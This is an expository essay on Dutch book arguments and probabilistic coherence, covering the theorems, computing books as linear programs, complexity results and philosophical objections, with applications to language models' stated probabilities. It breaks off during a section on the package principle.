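# Dutch book arguments and AI agents: how incoherent betting prices can be exploited

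## Betting prices, coherence and the bookie

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at its own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. For about a century, philosophers and statisticians have used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, which will usually give a probability for an event when asked.

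The smallest case needs two bets. An agent thinks that a ticket paying 1 if it rains in London tomorrow is worth 0.60, and that a ticket paying 1 if London stays dry is worth 0.50. A bookie sells the agent both tickets at those prices, for a total of 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

| Weather | Ticket on rain (cost 0.60) | Ticket on dry (cost 0.50) | Agent's total |
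|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Dry | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

A 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day are each ordinary forecasts, but they are incoherent together because exactly one of the two events must happen. Prices that add up to less than 1 can be exploited too. If the agent's prices were 0.40 and 0.50, the other party would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.90, and the agent would have to pay out 1 the next day.

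### The terms of the bet

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *unit bet* is a contract, like the two tickets above, that pays 1 if a stated event occurs and 0 otherwise. The buyer pays the seller the price up front, and the seller owes the buyer 1 if the event occurs. An agent's *betting price* is the price at which it is indifferent between buying and selling the unit bet. Much of the literature calls this a betting quotient.

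If an agent cares only about money and values each further unit as much as the last, its betting price p equals its credence c. According to the agent's credence, the buyer gains 1 − p with probability c and loses p with probability 1 − c. The buyer's expected gain is therefore c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − p, and the seller's is p − c. The agent is indifferent between buying and selling only when p = c.

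Bets can be larger or smaller than 1. The *stake* is the amount the contract pays out, and the price scales with it: at a betting price of 0.60, a bet with a stake of 50 costs 30. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can perform Bayesian inference, uses a convention that keeps the bookkeeping short. A positive stake means that the agent buys, a negative stake that it sells. If s is the stake, q the betting price, and x is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the agent's gain on one bet is s(x − q). Over n bets the total is

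s₁(x₁ − q₁) + s₂(x₂ − q₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ − qₙ).

A Dutch book exists if someone can choose the stakes so that this total is negative in every outcome. In the London case both stakes are +1 and the total is −0.10 either way. Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so the amount lost is a poor measure of how bad the prices are. A better measure is the *guaranteed profit*, the most a bookie can be sure of winning per unit of total stake. For the London prices it is 0.10 on a total stake of 2, or 0.05.

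The *bookie* chooses the bets and the side the agent takes, at the agent's own prices. In an experiment Gillies describes in *The subjective theory*, the agent names a price before a psychologist chooses the stake, which can be positive or negative. The order matters because an agent that knew it would be buying would do well to name a low price, and one that knew it would be selling would do well to name a high one. Gillies gives the example of a share dealer. If you tell the dealer that you want to sell 100 BP shares and ask what they are worth, he will give a low figure, and if you tell him that you want to buy, he will give a high one. If you don't say which, he has to name the value he believes in. Real dealers avoid this problem, as Gillies notes, by quoting one price for buying and another for selling, so the single betting price is something of an idealization.

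The stake should also be small relative to the agent's wealth, since a person with £500 in savings has good reason to refuse a £500 bet on the weather at any odds. It should still be large enough for the agent to take the question seriously.

### Coherence and the axioms

Prices are *coherent* if they agree with at least one probability distribution, and so admit no Dutch book. If an agent has priced only a few events, its prices will usually agree with many distributions. For example, prices of 0.60 for rain in London and 0.20 for snow in Oslo agree with many distributions, which differ in how likely the two are to occur together. But an agent that prices rain in London at 0.60 and a dry day there at 0.50 is incoherent, because the probabilities of those two events must add up to 1.

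What makes an assignment of numbers a probability distribution is that it obeys three axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states them as follows, with P(A) for the probability of a proposition A:

- Non-negativity: no proposition has a probability below zero. P(A) ≥ 0.
- Normalization: a proposition that is true as a matter of logic has probability 1. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
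- Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The London prices cannot satisfy both of the last two. "It rains or it does not" is a tautology, so its probability must be 1. Its two halves exclude each other, so its probability must also be 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10.

Other requirements follow from these. P(rain) equals P(rain and wind) plus P(rain without wind), which can't be negative, so an agent that prices "rain and wind" above "rain" is incoherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* looks for Dutch books in relations like this one. It also checks sums that should equal an exact total, and cases where a model may price one event differently under two descriptions. For example, an agent might quote 0.60 for "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.55 for "tomorrow will not be dry". A bookie then sells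 it the first bet, buys the second from it, and keeps 0.05 whether or not it rains.

Coherence is a weak requirement. An agent that prices a bet on snow in London next July at 0.99 and a bet against it at 0.01 is coherent. Two agents with the same evidence can have very different coherent prices, and either may lose heavily to someone who forecasts better. A Dutch book shows that an agent's prices are inconsistent with one another, and a bookie can construct one without knowing which price is wrong.

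### Ramsey and de Finetti

The argument comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed it independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928, according to Gillies, and was the first to publish, in 1930.

Ramsey wanted to measure belief. He rejected the strength of the accompanying feeling as a measure, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. He instead measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, and took the odds the person will accept as a sound measure of that. He thought betting was common in ordinary life, since a person who goes to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. Ramsey mentions only in passing that a book could be made against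 an agent who breaks the laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable debate over what he meant the remark to show.

De Finetti went further and identified credences with betting quotients. He introduced the word "coherent" for quotients against which no one can make a Dutch book. The fullest early statement of his view is *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937), whose subtitle refers to the "logical laws" and "subjective sources" of foresight. The laws are the requirements of coherence, and everything else about a person's credences is up to that person. He tried the method by asking his students and the porter for betting quotients on Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best.

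De Finetti's early bets are in money, whereas Ramsey wanted stakes in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome. Late in life, de Finetti gave up betting as a foundation and preferred scoring rules, which grade a stated probability against what then happens. Ramsey treated a betting price as evidence of a credence, while de Finetti's early view was that the price is the credence. This difference seldom matters much in practice for humans, but it matters more for an AI system that quotes prices readily and whose beliefs, if it has any, are in dispute.

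### How a language model comes to have a price

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unwell" splits into "un" and "well"). Given a text, the model computes probabilities for each possible next token, called *token probabilities*. In Goldstein's invented example from *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a model might give "dull" a probability of 0.4, "fascinating" 0.3 and "irrelevant" 0.3 after the words "long explanations of AI are".

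The system must then choose one token from this distribution. With *greedy selection* it always outputs the most probable token, so the sentence ends in "dull" every time. With *sampling* it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes out about four times in ten. Chatbots normally sample, with settings that make improbable tokens rarer or more frequent. The system adds the chosen token to the text, computes a new distribution for the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Any reasoning the model writes before its final figure is therefore part of the text it uses to generate that figure.

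The same holds for a whole conversation. With each new user message, the model receives everything that either side has written so far. A *session* is one such conversation, and whether two questions fall in the same session makes a large difference to a Dutch book. If a model has answered 0.60 for rain and is then asked about a dry day in the same session, it can use the earlier figure to answer 0.40. When the second question opens a separate session, the model has no access to its first answer, but the bookie has both transcripts and can still combine the two answers.

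Researchers get a betting price from a model in two main ways. One is to ask for a probability. Goldstein quotes a prompt from a forecasting study by Halawi and colleagues (2024) that tells the model to return a number between 0 and 1 under all circumstances, and to fall back on the base rate if it cannot answer. Treating that number as a betting price assumes that the model would be willing to bet at the probability it states. The other way is to ask about the bet itself. In Goldstein's "Casino game", the model starts with a budget of 1,000 dollars and may buy or sell bets that pay 100 dollars if a proposition is true. The prompt tells it to assume that money has no diminishing marginal utility, and asks at what price it would be indifferent between buying and selling. An answer of "30 dollars" gives a betting price of 0.30.

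The betting price is the number the answer expresses, here 0.30. It is easy to confuse with the token probability, which is how likely the model was to produce that answer. In one of Goldstein's examples, the model gives "30 dollars" a token probability of 0.4, "20 dollars" 0.3 and "10 dollars" 0.3. Its price is always 0.30 under greedy selection, but under sampling it has no fixed price and may quote 0.30 in one session and 0.10 in the next for the same bet. A bookie who can hold the model to both answers can sell it the bet at 0.30 and buy it back at 0.10, gaining 0.20.

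Prices given as text are also rounded. A model that answers in whole percentages may well give 33% for each of three equally likely outcomes. Those prices add up to 0.99, so a bookie can collect 0.01 from rounding alone. More decimal places reduce this effect. In the main experiment of *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a model was instructed to give four decimal places when answering 14 questions for each pairing of a stock and a date. By the paper's calculation, rounding at that precision can yield at most 0.00005 per unit of stake.

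Prices like these raise four questions. First, exactly when does a set of prices expose an agent to a sure loss, and are coherent prices always safe? Second, what would such a loss show, given that an agent that never meets a bookie, or declines to bet, loses nothing? Third, how much may the bookie know? Someone who has already seen tomorrow's weather can win money from anyone, coherent or not, so losing to them doesn't show that the loser reasoned badly. Fourth, if the prices came from a language model, perhaps in separate sessions with no text in common, who or what has lost?

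## How incoherent prices yield a sure loss

The bookie in London sold two tickets, one of which had to pay. Other pricing mistakes call for different bets, but the *Dutch book theorem* covers them all. If an agent's prices break any of the three axioms, a bookie can choose bets at those prices that lose the agent money in every outcome. The proof gives a recipe for choosing the bets for each axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these recipes for stakes of 1.

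### A book for each axiom

Suppose an agent sets a price of −0.05 on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A negative price means the seller pays the buyer to take the ticket, so the bookie buys it. The agent pays the bookie 0.05 and owes another 1 if it rains, so it loses 0.05 if the weather is dry and 1.05 if it rains. Few agents would make this mistake, and a language model can't make it if it follows an instruction to answer with a number between 0 and 1.

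An agent can also misprice something that is bound to happen, such as "it rains or it does not". If the agent prices the ticket at 0.97, the bookie buys it and collects 1. If the agent prices it at 1.02, the bookie sells it for 1.02 and pays out 1. Either way, a single bet guarantees that the agent loses the difference between its price and 1.

Exploiting a violation of additivity takes three bets. Suppose an agent prices a home win in a football match at 0.45, a draw at 0.30, and "the home side wins or draws" at 0.70. A win and a draw exclude each other, so the last price should be 0.75. The bookie sells the agent the separate tickets on the win and the draw for 0.75 in total, and buys the combined ticket from the agent for 0.70. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the agent is certain to lose 0.05.

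| Result | Agent buys "win" (0.45) | Agent buys "draw" (0.30) | Agent sells "win or draw" (0.70) | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Draw | −0.45 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Away win | −0.45 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.05 |

The agent has paid 0.75 for two tickets that together pay exactly as much as the ticket it sold for 0.70. If the home side wins or draws, the agent collects 1 and owes the bookie 1. If the away side wins, no ticket pays. The agent therefore loses 0.05 whatever the result.

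If the agent had priced "win or draw" at 0.80 instead, the bookie would reverse all three bets, buying the two separate tickets for 0.75 and selling the combined one for 0.80. The agent would again lose 0.05. In general, the bookie buys whichever is cheaper, the combined ticket or the set of separate tickets, and sells the other, so the agent loses the difference between the two prices.

None of these bets looks bad to the agent, because each is at its own price for that event.

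### From recipes to a linear program

The recipes work when an agent has priced the events that an axiom connects, and often it hasn't. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates, Ames, Brand and Cole, will get a job, and that an agent prices each of these statements at 0.50: "Ames or Brand gets it", "Brand or Cole gets it" and "Ames or Cole gets it". No price is negative, none of the events is certain, and no two of them exclude each other, so none of the recipes applies directly. The prices are still incoherent, because exactly two of the statements will be true whoever gets the job. A bookie who buys all three tickets for 1.50 therefore collects 2.

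The general method in *Dutch Books for Language Models* starts with a list of *atoms*, the finest outcomes that the priced events can distinguish. Here there are three, one for each candidate. An *incidence matrix*, M, records which events occur in which atoms. It has a row for each event, a column for each atom, and a 1 wherever the event occurs in the atom.

| Event | Ames | Brand | Cole | Agent's price |
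|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames or Brand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brand or Cole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ames or Cole | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Write pᵢ for the agent's price for event i, and bᵢ for the bookie's stake on it. A positive stake now means that the bookie buys and a negative one that the bookie sells, which is the reverse of the convention for the agent's stakes. If atom j turns out to be the real one, the bookie gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) on event i. In a Dutch book these gains add up to more than zero for every atom j, and the guaranteed profit is the largest total that the bookie can be sure of when the stakes come to at most 1:

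guaranteed profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

For the three candidates, the best stakes are 1/3 on each event. The bookie pays 0.50 in total, collects 2/3, and gains 1/6, or about 0.167.

Finding the best stakes is a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The quantity to maximize is the profit t, and one constraint for each atom requires the bookie's total there to be at least t. The limit on stakes contains absolute values, which aren't linear, but writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold removes them. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a computer can solve the program in time that grows polynomially with the numbers of atoms and events.

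The guaranteed profit never falls when the agent prices more events, because the bookie can always stake nothing on the new ones. Many tests of language models check one relation at a time, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and a model can pass several such tests and still be incoherent. The linear program considers every combination of bets at once, so if it finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Andrews, who also co-wrote *Dutch Books for Language Models*, proposes using the program to evaluate and train AI systems partly for this reason.

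### Guaranteed profit as a distance

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the agent's prices are from being coherent. It equals the smallest δ such that the agent could become coherent without moving any price by more than δ. With the three candidates, moving each price from one half to two thirds makes the prices coherent, because they then agree with a distribution that gives each candidate a probability of one third. Each price moves by one sixth, which is the profit found above. Smaller moves would not be enough, because coherent prices must add up to 2 in this example.

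The first half of the proof shows that the bookie can't be sure of gaining more than δ. Some coherent prices are all within δ of the agent's, and some probability distribution π agrees with them. If the agent had quoted those coherent prices, every bet would have an expected gain of zero under π. The bookie's total gain would then average zero under π, so it would be zero or less in at least one atom. At the agent's actual prices, the bookie can gain at most δ more per unit staked. The total stake is at most 1, so the bookie gains at most δ in that same atom.

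To see that the bookie can always get as much as δ, imagine the betting as a game. The bookie chooses stakes, and an opponent tries to hold the bookie's gain down by choosing a probability distribution π over the atoms. Letting the opponent choose a distribution instead of a single atom makes no difference, because an average is never below the smallest of its terms. The bookie's expected gain is

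Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ),

where (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability that π gives to event i. This is linear in the stakes and linear in π, so the *minimax theorem* applies, and the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first.

Let the opponent move first, then. Once the bookie knows π, the best reply is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, buying if the price is too low and selling if it is too high. This gains exactly the largest gap between price and probability. The opponent will therefore choose the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which gives

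guaranteed profit = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

The right-hand side of the formula is the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent ones. This distance is zero exactly when the prices are coherent, so the formula implies the Dutch book theorem. The formula also applies to agents that have priced only some of the events.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives essentially the same proof and presents the result as already known. Computer scientists had measured the inconsistency of probability databases by the changes needed to repair them, while philosophers had measured the incoherence of agents by the losses a bookie could force on them. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that measures from the two fields correspond. The limit on the stakes determines which measure of distance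 matches the loss. In the football example, a limit of 1 on the total stake gives a profit of about 0.017, and moving each of the three prices by that much is enough to repair them. If the limit of 1 applied to each bet separately, the profit would be 0.05, which is the smallest total change that repairs the prices.

The formula implies that a guaranteed profit also sets a minimum on the agent's largest error. If the profit is 0.05, we know before seeing any outcomes that at least one of the agent's prices is off by 0.05 or more, whatever the right probabilities are.

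A small example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, from its experiment on stock returns, shows both readings of the number. Asked about a stock's return on the next trading day, a language model gave the following probabilities:

- 0.4000 that the return would lie between one standard deviation below zero and zero;
- 0.3833 that it would lie between zero and one standard deviation above;
- 0.8167 that it would lie somewhere in the two ranges together.

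The third figure, for the wider range, should be the sum of the other two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 too high. The bookie buys a third of a unit on each of the narrower ranges, for 0.2611 in all, and sells a third of a unit on the wider one for 0.2722. The bookie keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever the return is. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bookie collects a third of a unit and pays out a third, and if it falls outside both, no bet pays. The stakes must be equal for the payments to cancel in both ranges.

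The figure 0.0111 is also how far each of the three prices has to move to close the gap of 0.0334. The model could raise the first two by 0.0111 each and lower the third by 0.0111. The model also priced other ranges, but the best book places no bets on them.

### Why coherent prices are safe

The Dutch book argument also needs the *converse Dutch book theorem*: if an agent's prices obey the probability axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. If a bookie could make a book against coherent agents too, obeying the axioms wouldn't protect an agent from a sure loss, and the Dutch book theorem would give it no reason to be coherent.

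John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved this independently. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), Kemeny answered a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had applied the axioms of probability to degrees of confirmation (how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis) without justifying them. Kemeny justified them by proving that they are necessary and sufficient for such degrees to be fair betting quotients. In *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), Lehman attributed the term "dutch book" to professional bookmakers, who have to avoid such books in practice. He regarded his first theorem as essentially contained in de Finetti's work, and Andrews likewise credits the "if and only if" version to de Finetti.

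For a finite number of bets, the proof is the averaging step used above. If the prices agree with a distribution π, the bookie's expected gain under π is zero whatever the stakes, and a quantity that averages zero can't be positive in every atom. Suppose the agent in London had priced rain at 0.60 and a dry day at 0.40. A bookie with stakes b₁ and b₂ would gain 0.4(b₁ − b₂) in the rain and −0.6(b₁ − b₂) on a dry day, so whenever one gain is positive, the other is negative.

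The theorem depends on which outcomes count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but can't be proved by logic alone. An agent can therefore obey the axioms as stated earlier and still price it at 0.90. A bookie would buy the ticket for 0.90 and be certain to collect 1. In terms of the matrix, the agent has kept a column for an impossible outcome that the bookie has deleted. The converse theorem holds only if the axioms and the definition of a sure loss use the same list of outcomes. Using the same list is easy for a job with three candidates, but much harder for everything an agent might have an opinion about.

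A coherent agent can still accept some bets that it can lose but can't win. Suppose the agent prices "no snow in London next July" at exactly 1. The bookie sells it the ticket for 1, and the agent breaks even if there is no snow and loses 1 if there is. This isn't a Dutch book, because the loss isn't certain. A stricter standard rules out any set of bets that gives the agent a possible loss and no possible gain. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), the philosopher Abner Shimony called this standard "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness". To meet it, an agent must price only impossible events at 0 and only certain events at 1. Kemeny showed that the standard requires one more axiom than the usual ones, and he described this extra axiom as highly controversial.

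Kemeny and Lehman also allowed the bookie only finitely many bets. Suppose someone will pick a positive whole number, and an agent that thinks no number likelier than any other prices a ticket on each number at 0 but a ticket on "some number or other" at 1. No finite set of bets exploits these prices, since the number picked may be one the bookie left out. A bookie who could buy a ticket on every number would pay nothing and collect 1, but this loss is purely theoretical because nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets. To rule it out, the agent would have to obey *countable additivity*, which extends the addition rule to an infinite list of exclusive events. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage both rejected countable additivity as a requirement of rationality. It forbids treating an infinite list of possibilities as equally likely. For a finite collection of events, finite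 additivity is enough.

### Finding a book among many events

The linear program is quick to solve once the atoms are listed, but the list can be enormous. Ten statements that can each be true or false independently of the others give 1,024 atoms, twenty give about a million, and fifty give more than a quadrillion.

A cleverer method might avoid the list, but probably no method always works quickly. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether stated probabilities for logically related claims agree with any distribution is *NP-complete*. Someone who is handed the right solution can check it quickly, but a fast way of solving every case would also give fast ways of solving a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The problem stays this hard even when each claim has the form "A or B", where A and B are simple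 statements or their negations. Without probabilities, it is easy to decide whether claims of that form can all be true together.

The proof relies on colouring the points of a network with three colours, which has the same structure as scheduling exams in three time slots. Suppose a school has to do this, and exams with a student in common can't share a slot. An agent has no idea when any exam will be, so for each exam it sets a price of one third on each slot. It also sets a price of 1 on the claims that no exam is in two slots and that exams with a student in common never share a slot.

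Each of these prices looks sensible, but together they are coherent if and only if a timetable without clashes exists. If the prices agree with some probability distribution, then no outcome with positive probability has a clash or puts an exam in more than one slot. The prices also imply that each exam occupies one slot on average, so each exam must occupy exactly one slot in every such outcome, which makes the outcome a valid timetable. Conversely, if a valid timetable exists, rotating its slots gives two more. Giving each of the three timetables a probability of one third puts each exam in each slot with probability one third, as the agent's prices require.

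Checking these prices for coherence therefore means finding out whether the exams fit into three slots, and no known method does this quickly for every large school. If the exams don't fit, the agent is open to a Dutch book, but both the agent and the bookie may be unable to tell.

Coherent prices always have a short proof of coherence, because Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if an agent has priced m claims, a distribution over at most m + 1 atoms is enough to account for the prices. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof that a book wins in every outcome. To be sure of a proposed book, the bookie has to find its worst outcome. In general, this means finding the outcome that maximizes the total stake on the claims that come true, a problem that is also NP-complete.

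These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for claims of the form "A or B" when the links between statements never form a loop. De Bona and Finger point to methods that handle large problems by starting with a few atoms and adding another only when it would improve the fit. A test designer can also keep the list of atoms short. In the stock experiment, the events for a single day involve only four ranges of return, so there are only four atoms.

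Another way to make the task manageable is to look only for small books. With 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and checking each one takes only a tiny linear program. Dragonevskiy classes bookies by the largest number of claims they can combine in one book, and notes that for any fixed limit the work grows polynomially with the number of claims. The guaranteed profit never falls as the limit rises, and it reaches its maximum when the bookie can combine all the claims.

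A search for Dutch books with only a few bets can miss one that needs more. In the case of Ames, Brand and Cole, any two of the agent's prices are coherent together, but the three together are not. Suppose instead that there are eleven candidates and the agent prices "this one will not get the job" at 0.90 for each. Any ten of these prices are coherent together, since they fit a distribution that gives those ten candidates a 0.1 chance each and the eleventh no chance. But exactly ten of the eleven statements will come true, so a bookie who buys all eleven tickets for 9.90 collects 10. The profit is about 0.009 per unit of stake, much smaller than the 0.167 available with three candidates.

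Dragonevskiy seems to go too far in concluding that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level of this hierarchy. An agent could list a thousand logically possible outcomes and price every event at the share of them in which it occurs. Its prices would come from a probability distribution and so be fully coherent with little computation, though they might be poor forecasts. The hardness results apply to an agent that prices claims one by one, from separate pieces of evidence, and then has to check whether the prices are coherent. Moreover, no procedure can determine in general whether a sentence is a logical truth, so no agent can be sure of giving every such truth its proper price of 1.

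The bookie has an easier task than the agent because the bookie chooses the questions and needs only one set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. For example, the bookie can ask for prices on three claims about adjacent ranges of a stock's return and check them with a minute's arithmetic. To be safe from every bookie, an agent needs coherent prices across all the claims anyone might ask about, and it may have to set some of those prices before it knows what the other questions will be.

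## From sure loss to irrationality: premises and objections

A bookie can make a Dutch book against any incoherent prices and against no coherent ones. This is a fact about prices, and it doesn't yet show that anyone has reasoned badly. The further claim, that rational credences obey the probability axioms, goes by the name of *probabilism*. Reaching it takes premises about what credences do and about what is wrong with being open to a loss. Alan Hájek (2008), in his handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets the argument out in numbered steps. With the assumption about combining bets written as a premise of its own, it runs as follows:

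1. An agent's credences fix its betting prices.
2. An agent that finds each of several bets acceptable must find them acceptable together (the *package principle*).
3. If betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.
4. Being open to a Dutch book is a defect of rationality.
5. If betting prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.

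If all five hold, an agent whose credences break the axioms has a defect that it could avoid by obeying them.

The third and fifth premises are the Dutch book theorem and its converse. One objection to the fifth is that coherent agents aren't safe from every book. An agent with coherent prices today may have a bad rule for revising them tomorrow, and a bookie can exploit that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the converse theorem has to restrict which bets count, but adds that someone must then explain why avoiding books made up of those bets matters so much.

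### From credences to prices

The first premise, as stated, is false for bets in money. Hájek imagines someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home and will accept otherwise unreasonable odds to win it. The price this person pays reflects a wish to avoid a long walk as well as a credence.

De Finetti's answer was to limit the stakes. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling of its money is worth the same to it. If it has 1,000 and a credence of 0.5 in rain, it would pay at most 219 for a ticket that pays 500 if it rains, and it would want at least 281 to sell one. Those prices are 0.438 and 0.562 per unit of stake. For a ticket that pays 1, they are 0.4999 and 0.5001, which is close enough to the credence for most purposes.

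Ramsey's own remedy was to put the stakes in utility instead of money. This works, but utility is usually defined through a *representation theorem*, which starts from an agent's preferences between options. If the preferences satisfy certain conditions, the theorem supplies utilities and probabilities such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. As Hájek points out, a theorem that supplies probabilities along with utilities already provides an argument for probabilism, so the Dutch book argument may be redundant.

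A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. A runner who thinks she has an even chance of finishing a marathon might pay well over half the stake for a large bet on herself, because holding the ticket would make her train harder. Other bets can never pay out because nobody will ever settle them. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon should pay nothing for a ticket on it. A defender can reply that these bets are poor measures of credence and choose bets without these problems. But probabilism covers every credence, including those for which no such bet exists.

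An agent can avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. Some defenders rule this out by assuming *forced betting*, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the stakes and direction of each bet. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the best price to post may not match the agent's credence. Suppose an agent must price a claim that it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but does not know which. A credence of 0.5 fits its evidence. Posting 0.50 exposes it to a certain loss against an opponent who knows the answer, whereas posting 0 or 1 gives it some chance of losing nothing. So forced betting can give an agent a reason to post coherent prices without giving it a reason to have coherent credences. Most defenders now take the first premise to be about which bets an agent should evaluate as fair, and an agent can evaluate a bet as fair without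 taking it.

Brian Hedden's objection still applies after this change. He doubts that incoherent credences lead to incoherent prices at all. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates it with a man who is 60% confident that it will rain and only 20% confident that it won't. If his credence in rain set his price, he would value a ticket that pays £100 if it rains at £60, so he should be glad to sell it for £65. But his credences put the expected gain from the sale at 0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8, so he should refuse.

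The usual derivation that price equals credence tacitly assumes that an agent with credence c in winning a bet has credence 1 − c in losing it, which isn't true of this man. If he calculates his prices from his actual credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in a dry day, he is indifferent to a unit bet on rain when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.2p, which gives p = 0.75. The same calculation for a dry day gives 0.25. His prices therefore add up to exactly 1, even though his credences add up to 0.80, and a bookie who trades with him on these two events can't make a Dutch book against him.

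One of Pettigrew's two replies is that an incoherent agent is permitted either to price bets at its credences or to maximize expected gain, since it is at least reasonable to pay more for a bet the more confident one is of winning it. On this view, credences are defective if they even permit the agent to buy a sure loss. This reply makes the first premise weaker and easier to accept, but it requires a stronger fourth premise.

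His other reply does not use a Dutch book. Even if Hedden is right that agents should always maximize expected utility by their own credences, coherent or not, an incoherent agent that does so can still prefer an option that is worse whatever happens. In a version of Pettigrew's example with football results in place of the three possible worlds, an agent has credence 0.7 in a home win, 0 in "draw or away win", 0.8 in "home win or draw", and 0 in an away win. It has to choose between two options.

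| Result | Value of option A | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 78 | 74 |
| Draw | 77 | 74 |
| Away win | 77 | 75 |

Option A is better than option B in every row. Yet the agent's expected utility is 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 for A and 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 for B, so it chooses B. A Dutch book is bad because refusing all the bets would have been better in every outcome. Choosing B has the same defect, so an agent that avoids the Dutch book but makes this choice has gained little.

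Pettigrew proves that an agent of this kind always ranks the better option higher exactly when its credences are a probability distribution multiplied by some constant between 0 and 1. This result falls just short of probabilism because it allows the man's credences of 0.6 and 0.2, which are 0.8 times 0.75 and 0.25. To rule them out, Pettigrew needs the old link between credence and price in one special case, where an agent has some credence in a proposition and none in its negation. In that case, maximizing expected utility would absurdly require someone with credence 0.01 in rain and 0 in a dry day to pay up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. If that person may instead refuse to pay more than £1, as seems sensible, then someone with credence 0.8 in "it rains or it does not" may sell a £1 ticket on it for £0.80, and is certain to lose £0.20.

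### Buying and selling prices

Real agents often have one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. A risk-averse agent has a gap between the two, as the logarithmic example shows, and a gap may also reflect limited evidence. Delay can also create a gap, because a seller collects the price now and pays out, if at all, only later.

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on this pair of prices. The lower price is the most the agent will pay for a unit bet, and the upper price is the least for which it will sell one. The agent avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability between its lower and upper prices. Under such a distribution, the agent never pays more than a bet's expected value or sells one for less, so the averaging argument for single prices still applies. If no such distribution exists, some set of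 bets at the agent's prices guarantees it a loss, by the same minimax reasoning as before.

Suppose an agent will buy a ticket on rain for up to 0.55 and sell one for 0.65 or more, and will buy a ticket on a dry day for up to 0.40 and sell one for 0.50 or more. The midpoints, 0.60 and 0.45, add up to 1.05, so a bookie could make a Dutch book against the agent if it traded at those single prices. No Dutch book is possible at the prices the agent will accept, because any probability of rain from 0.55 to 0.60 is consistent with all four. If the agent raised its buying prices to 0.60 and 0.50, it would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return 1.

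With a spread between its buying and selling prices, an agent can avoid sure loss without obeying the probability axioms. C. A. B. Smith showed this in 1961, and Hájek describes an extreme case. An agent that buys nothing above 0 and sells nothing below 1 is safe from every bookie, whatever it believes, but it also turns down every bet worth having.

The London spread still contains a mismatch. Buying a dry-day ticket for 0.40 has the same result as selling a rain ticket for 0.60: a loss of 0.40 if it rains and a gain of 0.60 if it doesn't. Yet the agent accepts only the first bet. Walley's stricter condition forbids this, but the threat of a sure loss can't justify that condition, since no bookie can use the mismatch to guarantee that the agent loses money.

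### The package principle

The London book works only if an agent willing to buy each ticket on its own is also willing to buy both. Hájek lists Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher among those who reject this assumption. The basic objection is that one bet can change what another is worth.

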